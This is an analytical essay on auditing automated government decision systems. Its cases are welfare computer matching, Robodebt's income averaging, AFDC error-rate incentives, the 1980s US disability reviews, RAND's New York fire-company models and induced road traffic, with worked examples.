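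Shattuck objected that a match searches the records of everyone on a list without any reason to suspect them, then leaves the people it flags to prove their innocence. Project Match provided strong evidence for part of this argument. The Privacy Act of 1974 let an agency share a person's record without consent for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. The Civil Service Commission's own lawyer said that the government had plainly not collected payroll data to detect welfare abuse, but the commission released the data anyway. The Justice Department then advised against notifying employees, arguing that the project was a law enforcement programme. Shattuck and other critics pointed out that a law enforcement programme could hardly also be a routine use of payroll data.

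Courts mostly sided with the agencies on privacy, but the two men's disagreement about evidence matters more for someone checking a deployed system. For large matches, Kusserow proposed that officials verify only a sample of the hits to test the process and then act, taking care with any individual where doubt existed. Suppose officials check 200 of 10,000 hits and find that 180 are right. They have learned that the process is about 90 per cent accurate, which helps them decide whether the match is worth running again. But they still do not know which of the other 9,800 people are among the roughly 980 mistakes, so they need evidence about each person before stopping that person's income.

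### The 15,844 people in Massachusetts

Massachusetts had already tested how far officials could rely on a computer match. The Social Security Administration compared the state's welfare recipients with people who had reported earnings in the last quarter of 1977, and found 15,844 names on both lists. In March 1979 the state told all of these recipients to come to interviews and bring proof of their earnings since 1977. The notices described the interviews as eligibility reviews, but caseworkers had instructions to refer recipients for criminal investigation if they had been overpaid, unless the overpayment was the department's mistake.

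The recipients sued in the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts, in *15,844 Welfare Recipients v. King* (1979). In April the judge found that the state was running a criminal investigation disguised as a welfare review. He ordered it to suspend any cuts it had made based on the interviews, send a new notice, and return or destroy incriminating information.

Welfare department staff then read the files they already held on each person, which they could have done before sending any letters. This desk review cut the number of cases from 15,844 to about 6,000, eliminating 62 per cent of the cases in which people had been called in for questioning.

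Under the new procedure, caseworkers could ask only about current income and could demand proof of wages only for the previous five weeks. Fraud investigators worked separately and could not see what people had told their caseworkers. The recipients asked the court to stop these reviews too, arguing that wages from 1977 were weak evidence of income in 1979 because poor people change jobs so often. The judge refused, and the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the decision in December 1979.

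Part of the district judge's reasoning about the old data is weak. An economist who supported the recipients estimated that someone on welfare in 1977 had about a 60 per cent chance of having a job in 1979. The judge treated this as the likelihood of "current unreported employment". But a person can have a job and report it, and the figure also covered jobs with new employers. Still, the judge was deciding only whether the match could trigger a review, which requires much weaker evidence than ending a benefit. He added that old data would not always justify such checks, and that courts should consider the data's age and whether newer records were available.

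Under the ruling, the department could still cut off anyone who neither proved that the old job had ended nor let it ask the employer. An auditor should count those closures separately, as with tax audits that end without a reply, because they do not show that the match was correct.

### Verification, notice and the review boards

The 1984 law that expanded matching also required agencies to verify information independently before cutting a benefit under the programmes it covered. A year later, defendants in a Massachusetts lawsuit over a bank match agreed to investigate hits more thoroughly and to use a second identifier. Comparing the first few letters of the surname as well as the Social Security number, for example, removes many hits caused by a mistyped digit. This comparison costs almost nothing, but it cannot show whether the person is entitled to the money.

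Controls on the decision to match had been weaker. From 1979, the White House budget office required agencies to analyse costs and benefits before a match. According to OTA, agencies made quick estimates to satisfy the rule, and the budget office never turned a match down. The office dropped the requirement in 1982 after inspectors general complained of the burden. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1986) examined 17 matches at nine agencies and found too little information to judge whether any particular match paid for itself.

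The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 tried to control both the match and the action that followed. Ortiz (2022), in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, explains its main requirements:

- An agency must verify the information from a match before it reduces, suspends, ends or denies a payment.
- It must notify people that it will use their records in a match, and give them a chance to contest the findings.
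- It must analyse the costs and benefits of each matching programme and sign a written agreement with the other agency.
- A data integrity board within each federal agency must approve the agreements and oversee the programmes.

The boards had little effect. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) identified 71 matching programmes at 14 federal agencies and reviewed 277 of their 447 agreements in depth. No board had cancelled a match or refused to approve one as a result of the new process. The boards often could not tell whether a proposal was sound, because some agencies had estimated no costs or benefits and others had estimated only the costs. GAO also found no sign that boards used the privacy requirements to decide whether to approve a match.

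These findings concern the decision to run a match and do not show that verification failed. The verification requirement keeps a false hit from becoming a closed case and then a reported saving. Verification depends on people understanding what the agency thinks it has found. Massachusetts sent termination notices after a comparison with the welfare rolls of neighbouring states, and in *Febus v. Gallant* (1994) the federal court there ruled that the notices were unlawfully vague. The 1988 Act covers matches that involve a federal agency, so a comparison between states alone would fall outside it.

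Roger Clarke, an Australian specialist in data surveillance, studied the use of cost-benefit analysis for computer matching in two countries and judged the analysis ineffectual. He argued that it would remain so until someone outside the agencies imposed suitable controls. An Australian agency later removed the check on individual cases as well.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency had long matched its records against those of the tax office. When the two disagreed, staff investigated and could ask the employer for payroll records before claiming a debt. After a pilot in 2015, the government automated most of this work in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

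The tax office's figures usually covered a whole year, but welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight. The agency asked people to explain any difference, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they did not answer or no longer had their payslips, the program spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses the job, and then correctly declares no income while receiving a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The tax office's record of A$26,000 for the year is also accurate, and it is correctly matched to the benefit record. Averaging then assigns the person an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefit. If that income is too high to qualify for the benefit, the program bills them for 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, although they owe nothing.

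Robodebt lacked independent verification, which the American laws of 1984 and 1988 required before an agency cut a benefit. A difference between two files prompted the inquiry, and the Australian agency then settled it using an average drawn from one of the same files. The agency sent people letters, but these could not replace verification when it treated a failure to reply as agreement.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid. It had wrongly collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

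Robodebt was mainly an error repeated on a huge scale, because the debts did not change the averaging rule or train a new version of it. But in January 2017, as complaints spread, the minister for social services defended the scheme by saying that it was working well and citing about A$300 million that the first letters had raised. That total included debts that existed only because of the averaging, so using it as evidence that the scheme worked was circular. The agency could have tested the method by picking a few hundred averaged debts at random and asking the employers what they had paid in each fortnight. Random error-rate checks and appeals can find mistakes that verification misses, but they are a poor substitute for checking each debt before demanding the money.

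## Looking for wrongful refusals as well as overpayments

Verification protects people whom a computer match has flagged, but not a family that qualifies for welfare and loses its payment over a missed appointment. An agency finds such mistakes only if it also checks the people it has refused or cut off. In two American programmes of the 1970s and 1980s, officials drew random samples and reviewed cases in detail, but acted mainly on payments to people who did not qualify.

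### Quality control in family welfare

Each month, every state drew two random samples of its AFDC cases, one of families receiving benefits and the other of applications it had refused and cases it had closed. GAO's *Issues and Alternatives for Reforming Quality Control Systems* (1986) describes how state reviewers then contacted recipients and their sources of income, verified what they owned, and recorded any errors. Federal reviewers rechecked between a sixth and a third of the completed cases and used a standard formula to combine their findings with the state's. They also checked every case the state had dropped from its sample for errors.

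The payment error rate was the result that mattered. It was the share of benefit dollars that went to ineligible families or exceeded what eligible families were due, so it left out underpayments and wrongful refusals. Reviewers calculated separate rates for those, but by 1986 most states faced no penalty or reward based on them.

Reviewers did count missing paperwork as an error. If a file lacked a required Social Security number, they recorded a "technical" error and treated the payment as wrong, even though the number would not have changed the benefit amount. A caseworker could therefore lower the error rate by demanding more documents and closing the cases of families who did not supply them.

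The federal government paid more than half the cost of AFDC benefits, and in 1973 it threatened to stop reimbursing states for errors above certain limits. The limits were 3 per cent for ineligible families and 5 per cent for overpaid ones. GAO reported that the first national reviews under the new rules found rates of about 10 and 23 per cent. A court rejected those limits in 1976 but accepted that the government could set reasonable ones. From fiscal 1984 the limit was 3 per cent of benefit dollars. A state that spent $500 million on benefits, half of it federal money, would lose $7.5 million if its error rate was 6 per cent.

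Collecting the penalties was slow. In 1985, the government billed 22 states a total of $69.2 million for fiscal 1981. California, whose share was about $35 million, sent some 59,000 pages to support its waiver request.

### More paperwork and more closed cases

The threat of penalties affected agencies well before any state paid one. Jordan, Matthews and colleagues (1981), in *Corrective Action and AFDC Dynamics*, studied six jurisdictions in New York, California and Florida, where agencies had tightened applications, rechecked families' eligibility and, in California, required monthly income reports. They described quality control as a circular process in which agencies identified errors, analysed them and took corrective action. The next sample was drawn after those changes, so the results of one review could affect the results of the next.

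Evelyn Brodkin and Michael Lipsky argued in *Quality Control in AFDC as an Administrative Strategy* (1983) that this process made welfare harder to get. States risked penalties for being too generous but not for being too strict, so offices had a reason to ask for more proof.

Figures from New York City fit that argument. Dehavenon (1990), in *Charles Dickens Meets Franz Kafka*, counted "administrative" closings, which were not directly due to a change in a family's income, composition or need. A recipient could lose benefits this way by missing a required interview. The figures cover AFDC and the city's other cash assistance.

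| | 1975 | 1977 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly caseload | 330,377 | 360,625 | 386,654 |
| Administrative closings | 72,660 | 169,716 | 191,280 |
| Other closings | 43,411 | 41,375 | 116,293 |
| Administrative closings per 100 cases | 22 | 47 | 49 |

Most of the rise in administrative closings came between 1975 and 1977. Closings for other reasons fell slightly in those two years, so a general increase in families leaving welfare probably doesn't explain it. But New York nearly went bankrupt in 1975 and had its own reasons to cut spending, and it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the rise came from that pressure and how much from federal pressure. By 1986 other closings had grown about as much as administrative ones.

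Dehavenon acknowledged that no data showed directly how many of these people still qualified. The count also includes some families more than once, because an office could close a case, reopen it and close it again. New York's welfare agency called this "churning".

Timothy Casey and Mary Mannix, whose 1986 study Dehavenon cites, found that procedural denials made up about half of all AFDC denials nationwide in 1984, up about 300 per cent since 1972. The National Center for Law and Economic Justice, an advocacy group and a party to the dispute, estimated that one million eligible families were denied AFDC each year, which would be more than a quarter of the roughly 3.7 million families then on the rolls. There is good evidence that offices closed and refused more cases on procedural grounds, but nobody has established how many of those families were eligible.

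### Why a falling error rate was not enough

Defenders of quality control could point to the AFDC payment error rate, which fell from 16.5 per cent in 1973 to 6 per cent in 1984. Wrong payments in AFDC and Food Stamps together still came to almost $2 billion a year. GAO noted that people credited the threat of penalties with encouraging states to reduce errors, but it found the effect unclear. Some of the fall in the error rate came from new definitions of an error and from simpler rules.

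States also had a reason to overlook errors, as GAO had warned in 1980. A letter from the California Department of Social Services gives the state's error rate for one period as about 2.9 per cent by its own findings and 5.2 per cent after federal adjustment. The federal recheck helped guard against this underreporting, but it did nothing about the errors that the official rate left out.

An invented example shows how much that could matter. A welfare office receives 1,000 applications, 800 of them from eligible families. It then starts requiring more documents, which keeps out some ineligible families but also some eligible ones. All benefits are the same size.

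| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible families paid | 780 | 700 |
| Eligible families refused | 20 | 100 |
| Ineligible families paid | 60 | 20 |
| Ineligible families refused | 140 | 180 |
| Official error rate (wrong payments as a share of all payments) | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| Share of refusals that were wrong | 12.5% | 35.7% |
| Total wrong decisions | 80 | 120 |

The office now meets the 3 per cent limit but makes 50 per cent more mistakes than before. Reviewing more payments would only make the 2.8 per cent figure more precise. The sample of refusals would reveal the problem, but only if reviewers checked whether each family qualified. If they checked only whether the office had followed its rules, they would count a refusal over a missing document as correct.

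The example also shows why it is hard to blame the penalties alone. Suppose each benefit is worth $4,000 a year and the federal government pays half. The state avoids a penalty of about $70,000, but it also saves $240,000 on its share of benefits by paying 120 fewer families. A state short of money might have tightened its rules even without the threat of a federal penalty.

Food Stamps used a more balanced measure. A state could get extra money for administration if its overpayments and underpayments together stayed within 5 per cent and its rate of wrongful refusals was below the previous year's national average. Seventeen states earned a total of $10.5 million this way in 18 months. When GAO considered extending the bonus to AFDC, one disadvantage it listed was that fewer wrongful refusals would mean larger caseloads and higher costs. A letter in the Alaska Legislature's files about a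 1984 bill shows that the state supported softer rules on errors but objected to a clause that included underpayments.

### The disability reviews of 1981 to 1984

Social Security disability insurance pays workers whose medical condition keeps them from doing any substantial work. State agencies make the medical decisions under rules set by the Social Security Administration. In the 1970s the agencies rechecked few of the people already on the rolls, and concern grew that many had recovered or had never qualified.

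Two random samples seemed to confirm that many people receiving disability benefits were ineligible. Edward Densmore of GAO described them to the Senate in August 1982, in *Social Security Administration's Program for Reviewing the Continuing Eligibility of Disabled Persons*. The first study, of about 3,000 cases in 1979, put the share of ineligible people at up to 20 per cent. The second, of 2,817 cases, put it at 26 per cent and the cost at about $4 billion a year.

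A 1980 law required that, starting in January 1982, every Social Security disability beneficiary not classed as permanently disabled be reviewed at least every three years. The Reagan administration began these reviews early, in March 1981, partly because they might save money. Another reason, according to Collins and Erfle's *Social Security Disability Benefits Reform Act of 1984* (1985), was to spread out the first year's work.

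In March and April 1981, officials picked the first cases from people under 50 whose claims dated from 1973 to 1975, when they believed the quality of decisions had been lowest. From May they used profiles based on age, total benefits, number of dependants and similar facts. The aim was to find the people most likely to lose their benefits in a review.

At first, state agencies ended benefits in close to half the reviews. *Social Security* (Koitz, 1984), a briefing for Congress, reports that by December 1983 the agencies had reviewed 1,297,000 people and decided to end benefits for 476,000. Between February 1982 and September 1983, administrative law judges, who hold hearings within the Social Security Administration, decided 152,000 appeals against such decisions and restored benefits in 92,000, or 61 per cent.

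The high rate of terminations was weak evidence that the profiles worked. Their designers wanted to predict whom examiners would find ineligible, and examiners then found many of those people ineligible. If examiners were too strict, the profiles would have directed them to the people they were most likely to wrongly find ineligible. This validation is circular, but it isn't a documented feedback loop, because nobody has shown that officials used the review results to revise the profiles.

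### Why internal checks agreed and judges did not

The clearest evidence comes from a Social Security study of more than 3,600 disability decisions by judges, who had awarded benefits in 64 per cent of the cases. The agency's assessors, using the state agencies' criteria, would have awarded them in 13 per cent.

A reviewer who uses the same rulebook as the examiner can catch a misread test result, but will repeat any mistake in the rulebook itself. Densmore described an Ohio man who had received benefits since 1971 because of the combined effect of high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The new medical evidence was essentially the same as the old, but the state agency now considered each condition separately, found none severe enough by itself, and stopped his benefits. A reviewer who also considered the conditions separately would have approved the decision.

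The rules had also changed for other people. A man in New York qualified for benefits in 1975 after a heart attack, under standards that required proof of the attack and chest discomfort. Standards issued in 1979 required particular test results, and he lost his benefits although his heart readings showed similar abnormalities in 1974 and 1982. In another Social Security study, examiners reviewed over 21,000 cases and ended benefits in about 7,000. Only 51 per cent of those 7,000 people had improved medically, and in 35 per cent of the cases the condition was the same as when the benefits began, or worse.

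The random samples of 1979 to 1981 had the same weakness. They represented everyone on the rolls, but Social Security's own examiners and doctors decided who was disabled. The second study found 26 per cent ineligible. If judges would have reinstated two-thirds of them, the figure by the judges' standard would have been about 9 per cent. The samples also included only people receiving benefits, so they left out anyone the agency had wrongly refused.

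The law made some of the checks one-sided. Before new payments began, the Social Security Administration had to review 35 per cent of state decisions in the claimant's favour in fiscal 1982, and 65 per cent after that, but the quota did not cover refusals. The agency's quality checkers also sent cases back to the states with a stricter reading of what counted as a "severe" condition, and the states then refused more claims for slight impairments.

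An audit of procedure would have missed most of this. GAO examined 98 reviews in four states and found none in which the state had denied someone time to present evidence. Terminations took 127 days on average. But GAO criticized the practice of relying on evidence from the last two or three months, which can mislead when an illness comes and goes. In Pennsylvania, a doctor who examined a man with schizophrenia a single time found him "fairly alert and responsive", and the state decided to stop his benefits. It reversed the decision after his own doctor reported that he had been hospitalized repeatedly since 1950.

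Judges saw the claimant, could call medical experts, accepted new evidence and used different criteria. The first stage of appeal offered much less of this, because a second team from the same state agency reviewed the file without meeting the claimant. Collins and Erfle report that many claimants and their lawyers considered this stage a rubber stamp.

### The administration's reply and the 1984 reform

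The administration had reasonable arguments. Congress had ordered the reviews, and they did find people who had recovered, gone back to work or died. GAO had pressed the agency to remove ineligible people before criticising how the agency did so. Opponents of a rule protecting people who had not improved also pointed out that it would treat people with the same condition differently, because those already on the rolls would keep a benefit that new applicants would be refused.

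From 1982, officials also let people under review have an interview at a local office and required states to collect 12 months of medical evidence. In June 1983 the administration temporarily exempted about 135,000 people with mental impairments from review and began choosing other cases at random. Terminations fell from about 45 per cent of reviews in 1982 to 37 or 38 per cent in late 1983. Random selection alone would have lowered the rate, so the fall is not good evidence that examiners had become more accurate.

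In January 1984 the administration opposed further legislation, saying that these changes had made it unnecessary and that one bill might cost $6 billion over five years. By then, about 30 states had stopped ending benefits or adopted more lenient procedures, some under court order. In April the administration suspended most reviews.

Congress passed the reform unanimously, and Ronald Reagan signed it in October 1984. The agency could now end benefits only with substantial evidence that a person had improved and could work, or that an exception applied, such as a mistake in the original award. It had to consider the combined effect of all a person's conditions and make every reasonable effort to get evidence from the person's own doctor. People could keep their benefits until a judge decided their case, though they might have to repay the money if they lost.

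Undoing earlier mistakes was harder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Social Security's Plan to Restore Lost Benefits Snarled in Red Tape*, the government prepared in early 1985 to restore benefits to as many as 500,000 people, but many had moved since losing their benefits.

### What appeals can measure

The 61 per cent reversal rate does not mean that 61 per cent of all terminations were wrong, because the people who appealed were not a random sample. A smaller study that followed people from the first decision gives a better idea of the possible range. State agencies had ended benefits for 6,683 people in 1980 and 1981, and about 3,360 of them appealed to a judge. By March 1982 judges had decided 2,451 of these appeals and restored benefits in 1,647, or 67 per cent. If the remaining appeals turned out the same way, the share of all 6,683 terminations that judges would have reversed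 depends on the people who never appealed:

| Assumption about those who did not appeal | Share of all terminations that judges would reverse |
|---|---|
| None would have won | 34% |
| They would have won as often as the others | 67% |
| All would have won | 84% |

Even the lowest figure is high enough to justify stopping to investigate. The true figure could be close to it or well above it. Some people presumably did not appeal because they knew they had recovered, but others may have been too ill to appeal or unable to wait the six to twelve months that some hearings took. An agency that treats every unappealed decision as correct is assuming that the first row of the table is right.

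A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time. The claimant may have become sicker or found a better medical record, and judges can be too lenient. An auditor should ask judges to record why they reversed each decision, and separate reversals based on new evidence from those based on disagreement about the rules.

Changes to the appeal process could also lower the reversal rate without any improvement in the original decisions. When people can keep their benefits during an appeal, more of them have a reason to appeal, including some with weak cases. The 1984 law also made published standards binding on both state agencies and judges. This treats people more equally, but it makes judges a less independent check on the standards.

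Appeals miss overpayments, because nobody appeals against a benefit that should have stopped, whereas the AFDC error rate missed wrongful refusals. An agency could find both kinds of error by taking a random sample of all its decisions, including refusals that nobody contested, and giving each case a full hearing before someone who does not know the original result. If the sample included 200 uncontested terminations and judges reversed 40 per cent of them, the estimated reversal rate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. The agency would have to pay for the hearings and help people attend, because the sample would no longer be random if only willing people took part.

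## Comparing planning models with what happened: fire companies and traffic

A planning model forecasts what will happen to a district or a road network, but once a city has acted on the forecast, it sees only one outcome. Anyone checking the model has to compare the forecast with that outcome and also estimate what would have happened otherwise. A judge could reopen a disability case and find that the first decision was wrong, but nobody could rerun the 1970s in New York without closing any fire companies. Analysts measured fire engines' travel times and road traffic carefully, yet they argued for decades about what the planning decisions had caused.

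### From area to distance

Fire alarms in New York rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources stayed almost constant. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) describes the New York City-RAND Institute's response. It is partly an insider's account, because Kolesar worked on the project. Experiments with real fire cover would have been expensive or dangerous, so the analysts built a computer simulation of the fire service and used it to check simpler formulas.

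The most useful formula grew out of a remark by Edward Blum, the project's leader, that "distance is the square root of area". If *n* companies share a district of *A* square miles, each covers *A*/*n* square miles on average, and the distance across such a patch grows with the square root of its area. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, confirmed the rule with theory, simulation and measurements. An engine already at a fire cannot go to another, so the formula counts only the companies that are free:

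average distance = *c* × √(*A* ÷ (*n* − *b*))

Here *b* is the average number of busy companies, and *c* depends on the street pattern and the firehouse locations. For a street grid with firehouses at random points, *c* is about 0.6. In the invented districts below, each alarm occupies one company for half an hour, and the city closes one company in each district.

| | Dense district | Spread-out district |
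|---|---|---|
| Area in square miles | 4 | 16 |
| Companies before the closing | 12 | 10 |
| Alarms an hour | 6 | 2 |
| Companies busy on average | 3 | 1 |
| Average distance before | 0.40 miles | 0.80 miles |
| Average distance after | 0.42 miles | 0.85 miles |
| Extra distance for each alarm | 0.024 miles | 0.049 miles |
| Extra distance for all alarms in an hour | 0.15 miles | 0.10 miles |

Closing the company in the dense district adds more travel in total, because that district has three times as many alarms. But a planner who looks at the average response will close that company, because distances there are short and hardly change.

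In 1975 the institute produced a firehouse-siting model that made this kind of calculation for every alarm box in a region, using past alarm frequencies. The fire department still had a version in 2003, when the mayor closed six firehouses. Green and Kolesar found that this version could no longer weight response times by the number of incidents, which is in effect the last row of the table. Nobody understood the old code well enough to restore that feature, so staff made rough adjustments by hand.

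### Response time as a stand-in for losses

The city wanted fewer deaths and less damage from fires, but the models calculated travel times. To estimate the harm from closing a fire company, an analyst has to convert distance into travel time, and then travel time into deaths and damage.

The institute tested the conversion from distance to travel time by timing real fire engines. Some of the stopwatches were thrown against firehouse walls. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* (1975) reports the results. On a short trip an engine is always speeding up or slowing down, so the time grows with the square root of the distance. On a longer trip it reaches a cruising speed, after which each extra mile adds the same amount of time. Halving the number of free companies raises the average distance by 41 per cent, but on short trips it raises the travel time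 by only about 19 per cent. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* (1975) combined the steps into one equation and tested it in New York. According to MTAS's *Estimating the Travel Time of Fire Apparatus*, ISO, a company that rates fire protection, still uses a RAND travel-time equation.

The RAND analysts had much less evidence for converting response times into losses. They wrote in 1975 that they presumed shorter response times would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown" (quoted in Thomson 2012).

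RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* tried to estimate the effect of distance on damage. It classed a fire as serious if more than 15 per cent of the building's contents were destroyed, and estimated that 3 to 7 per cent of fires were already serious when the engines set out. In frame and other non-fireproof buildings, the share serious on arrival typically rose by about 5 per cent for each extra mile. At that rate, the extra 0.024 miles in the dense district would raise it by about a tenth of one per cent. This supports the view that one well-chosen closing does little harm on an average day, but it is weak evidence about a night when fires have already drawn away every company nearby.

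Travel time also does not measure what a crew can do when it arrives. In 1975 the city cut engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five, which would not have changed any travel-time forecast.

### Closings and fires in the 1970s

The city closed six companies and moved seven in 1972, when alarms had dipped slightly and money was getting tighter. By 1974 it was in a severe budget crisis, and the mayor's office asked for more closings. Green and Kolesar write that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies.

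Other counts differ. Deborah and Roderick Wallace, who studied the city's fires for years, counted 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975. Wolfe, in *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, counted 28 companies disbanded and 23 opened between 1965 and 1977, though her figures for the five boroughs add up to only 21 openings. The counts are confusing partly because the department could disband a company and form another at the same address. To study the effect of the cuts, a researcher would have to count the crews within reach of each neighbourhood each year.

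Fires were increasing long before the cuts. Alarms nearly doubled between 1963 and 1968, years before the closings of 1972. Fires in buildings reached 56,810 in 1976, of which 13,996 were in the Bronx. By 1978 they had fallen by 21 per cent in the city and 28 per cent in the Bronx, although the closed companies had not generally reopened. This fall does not show that the closings were harmless, because the Bronx lost about 303,000 residents during the decade and the neighbourhoods that had already burned had less left to burn.

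### The Wallaces, Flood and the replies

The Wallaces argued that the models had helped to cause the destruction. Thomson summarizes their four criticisms:

- The analysts judged fire cover by calculated travel time when they should have used deaths, injuries, damage and the workload of the crews.
- They validated the models only against a simulation, and the results conflicted with how fires were really fought in New York.
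- The cuts based on the models made almost every measure of firefighting worse.
- The decline started a fire epidemic that spread from one neighbourhood to the next.

In 1980 Chaiken and other RAND analysts replied to the Wallaces in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*. They complained that the Wallaces had been making the same allegations for more than three years, and were now using a paper by Chaiken, which barely mentioned New York, to raise them again.

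The criticism about validation is only partly right. The analysts had tested the travel-time forecasts against timings of real engines as well as a simulation. After the 2003 closings, the fire commissioner also told the city council that three months of actual data confirmed the siting model's predictions. The Wallaces' objection was sound on one point, because none of these checks tested whether travel time was a good stand-in for losses.

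Joe Flood revived the argument in his 2010 book *The Fires*. *Pencil Pushers the Culprit in New York Fires* (Halbur, 2010) summarized the book's thesis that RAND suggested cuts to save money and deadly fires followed in the city's poorest neighbourhoods. Flood also blamed John O'Hagan, the fire chief and later commissioner, for using the models to please politicians and developers.

Wolfe, a member of O'Hagan's family, replied that RAND "was not in the room" when the department made its decisions, and that Flood cited no internal memo or report showing how the department made them. She also pointed out that Flood was wrong to write that one Bronx census tract had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. The census recorded 836 housing units there in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980. By her own count, 38 other Bronx tracts did lose at least half their housing units.

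Wolfe found that the city disbanded seven of the 12 backup companies central to Flood's case and moved the other five within the same borough, four of them no more than three-quarters of a mile. She has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the census tables and company lists are easy to check.

The two sides also disagree about deaths. Flood says the city's fire death rate doubled during O'Hagan's 14 years in charge. Wolfe put the rise at about 61 per cent per resident and argued that deaths per fire had not increased. But if the cuts caused additional fires, as the Wallaces claimed, deaths per fire could have stayed level even as more people died.

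Arson is the main rival explanation, but estimates of its extent differ. Flood put arson below 7 per cent in the late 1970s. A chief quoted in 1977 thought that 25 to 40 per cent of building fires were deliberate, and that fire marshals would confirm this if they investigated them all. Each year from 1972 to 1977 the marshals confirmed arson in between 3,600 and 4,600 fires, equal to 7 to 9 per cent of the building fires in 1977. The low figure is therefore probably due to marshals investigating only some of the fires.

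### Which links the fire records support

There is good evidence that the models influenced decisions. Green and Kolesar say that they helped identify which companies to close, and that the strength of the analysis helped the city defeat lawsuits by the firefighters' union and the affected neighbourhoods. But the city wanted closings because of its budget, and politics also affected which companies it chose. RAND's advice did not always prevail. The union blocked every plan to put more companies on duty in the evening, when fires peaked.

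Closing a fire company lengthens the average trip to a fire, other things being equal. The two sides dispute whether the closings also caused more fires, and neither has produced a convincing comparison. A better test would compare neighbourhoods that lost a company with similar ones that narrowly kept theirs. If the department's ranked lists of candidates for closure still exist, a researcher could treat the last company closed as a cutoff, much as Dell and Querubin used cutoffs in the hamlet scores.

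The siting model used past alarms, so any extra fires could have entered its later runs. But in the formula, more alarms make a district look worse protected, which would be a reason to add a company. Doubling the alarms in the dense district would leave six companies free instead of nine and raise the average distance from 0.40 to 0.49 miles, a much larger change than the closing caused. For closings to lead to more closings, the fires would have to empty a neighbourhood until it had few alarms and seemed to need few companies. That may have happened somewhere, but nobody has documented it happening through the models' inputs.

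A different feedback effect has better support. When a city has money, it puts new companies where fires are common, which shortens response times there. When it has to make cuts, those short times make the same districts seem to have more companies than they need. This can happen without any rise in fires if the department judges need by response times that its earlier spending has improved. The RAND analysts partly guarded against this by comparing districts with similar hazards. Thomson mapped the six companies that New York closed in 2003 and the 20 that it proposed to close in 2011, when average response time was one of the criteria. Of these 26 companies, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

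### How new roads fill

Road planners could easily measure outcomes by counting cars. In the 1950s, planners in Detroit and Chicago asked households about their trips. They used expected population, jobs and car ownership to forecast future trips between districts of the city, and assigned those trips to roads. The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 tied construction to forecasts of this general kind by requiring the new interstate highways to be adequate for the traffic forecast for 1975. British critics later called the approach "predict and provide".

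Many of these models assumed that the number of trips between any two places didn't depend on how fast the road was. But when a drive takes 20 minutes instead of 40, people may go more often, choose a more distant shop, give up the train or move further out. Driving that would not occur without the new road space is called induced traffic, and it is an outcome effect.

Suppose planners forecast 30,000 vehicles a day and build a road to carry them. On the old road, congestion would have held traffic at 24,000. The new road attracts 6,000 more, a fifth of the 30,000 counted after it opens. The count matches the forecast exactly, as it did for the inspection office that forecast 20 violations and recorded 20. The forecast seems right and the district seems to have needed the road, because nobody can tell from the count how much of the traffic the road itself attracted.

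British officials noticed the effect early. Goodwin (2026), in *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a report for the UK transport department, traces it to the Great West Road in London, which opened in 1925. The new road carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route, yet traffic on the old route did not fall. Car ownership was growing fast, so not all of that traffic was induced. By 1968 the transport ministry had better evidence that generated traffic on large schemes had often added 5 to 25 per cent to the normal forecast.

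Later estimates are similar. Travelwest's *Induced motor traffic* (2020) cites estimates that an average road improvement adds 10 per cent to existing traffic in the short term and 20 per cent in the long term. The effect can be stronger on a congested road. In a 2021 study reported by the Victoria Transport Policy Institute, David Metz found that widening the M25, London's orbital motorway, raised traffic by up to 23 per cent within two to three years but did not raise speeds.

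### The inquiry of 1994

In the late 1970s the ministry stopped allowing for induced traffic, except in a few special cases such as new estuary crossings. Goodwin could not find out exactly when or why. Two suggested reasons are that it simplified modelling and that it made some roads easier to justify. In 1980 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that objectors at road inquiries could not challenge the traffic forecasts used to justify the roads, in effect because the forecasts were government policy.

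A much larger road programme followed in 1989, based on the government's highest traffic forecasts to date. According to Hansard's *Road traffic studies*, a minister told Parliament that year that the department was asking its independent advisers, the Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment (SACTRA), to review the evidence on whether new roads create traffic. The committee, of which Goodwin was a member, finished its report in March 1994. It combined traffic counts, surveys, models and other methods, and concluded that induced traffic was real and that ignoring it could seriously distort the case for a road.

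A small amount of extra traffic can remove a large part of the benefit. Suppose 10,000 drivers a day each take 30 minutes to cross a city, and a new road would cut this to 20 minutes if nobody else used it. The saving is 100,000 minutes a day. Now let the faster trip attract another 1,000 drivers, who slow everyone to 24 minutes:

| | No induced traffic | With induced traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drivers | 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 minutes | 10,000 × 6 = 60,000 minutes |
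| New drivers | 0 | 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 minutes |
| Total benefit | 100,000 minutes | 63,000 minutes |

Each new driver is counted as gaining half of the six-minute saving, because some would have made the trip for a tiny improvement and gain almost the full six minutes, while others go only because of the last few seconds saved and gain almost nothing. Economists call this the rule of a half. In the example, 10 per cent more traffic cuts the benefit by 37 per cent. On an empty rural road, the same extra traffic would slow nobody, and the benefit would rise slightly.

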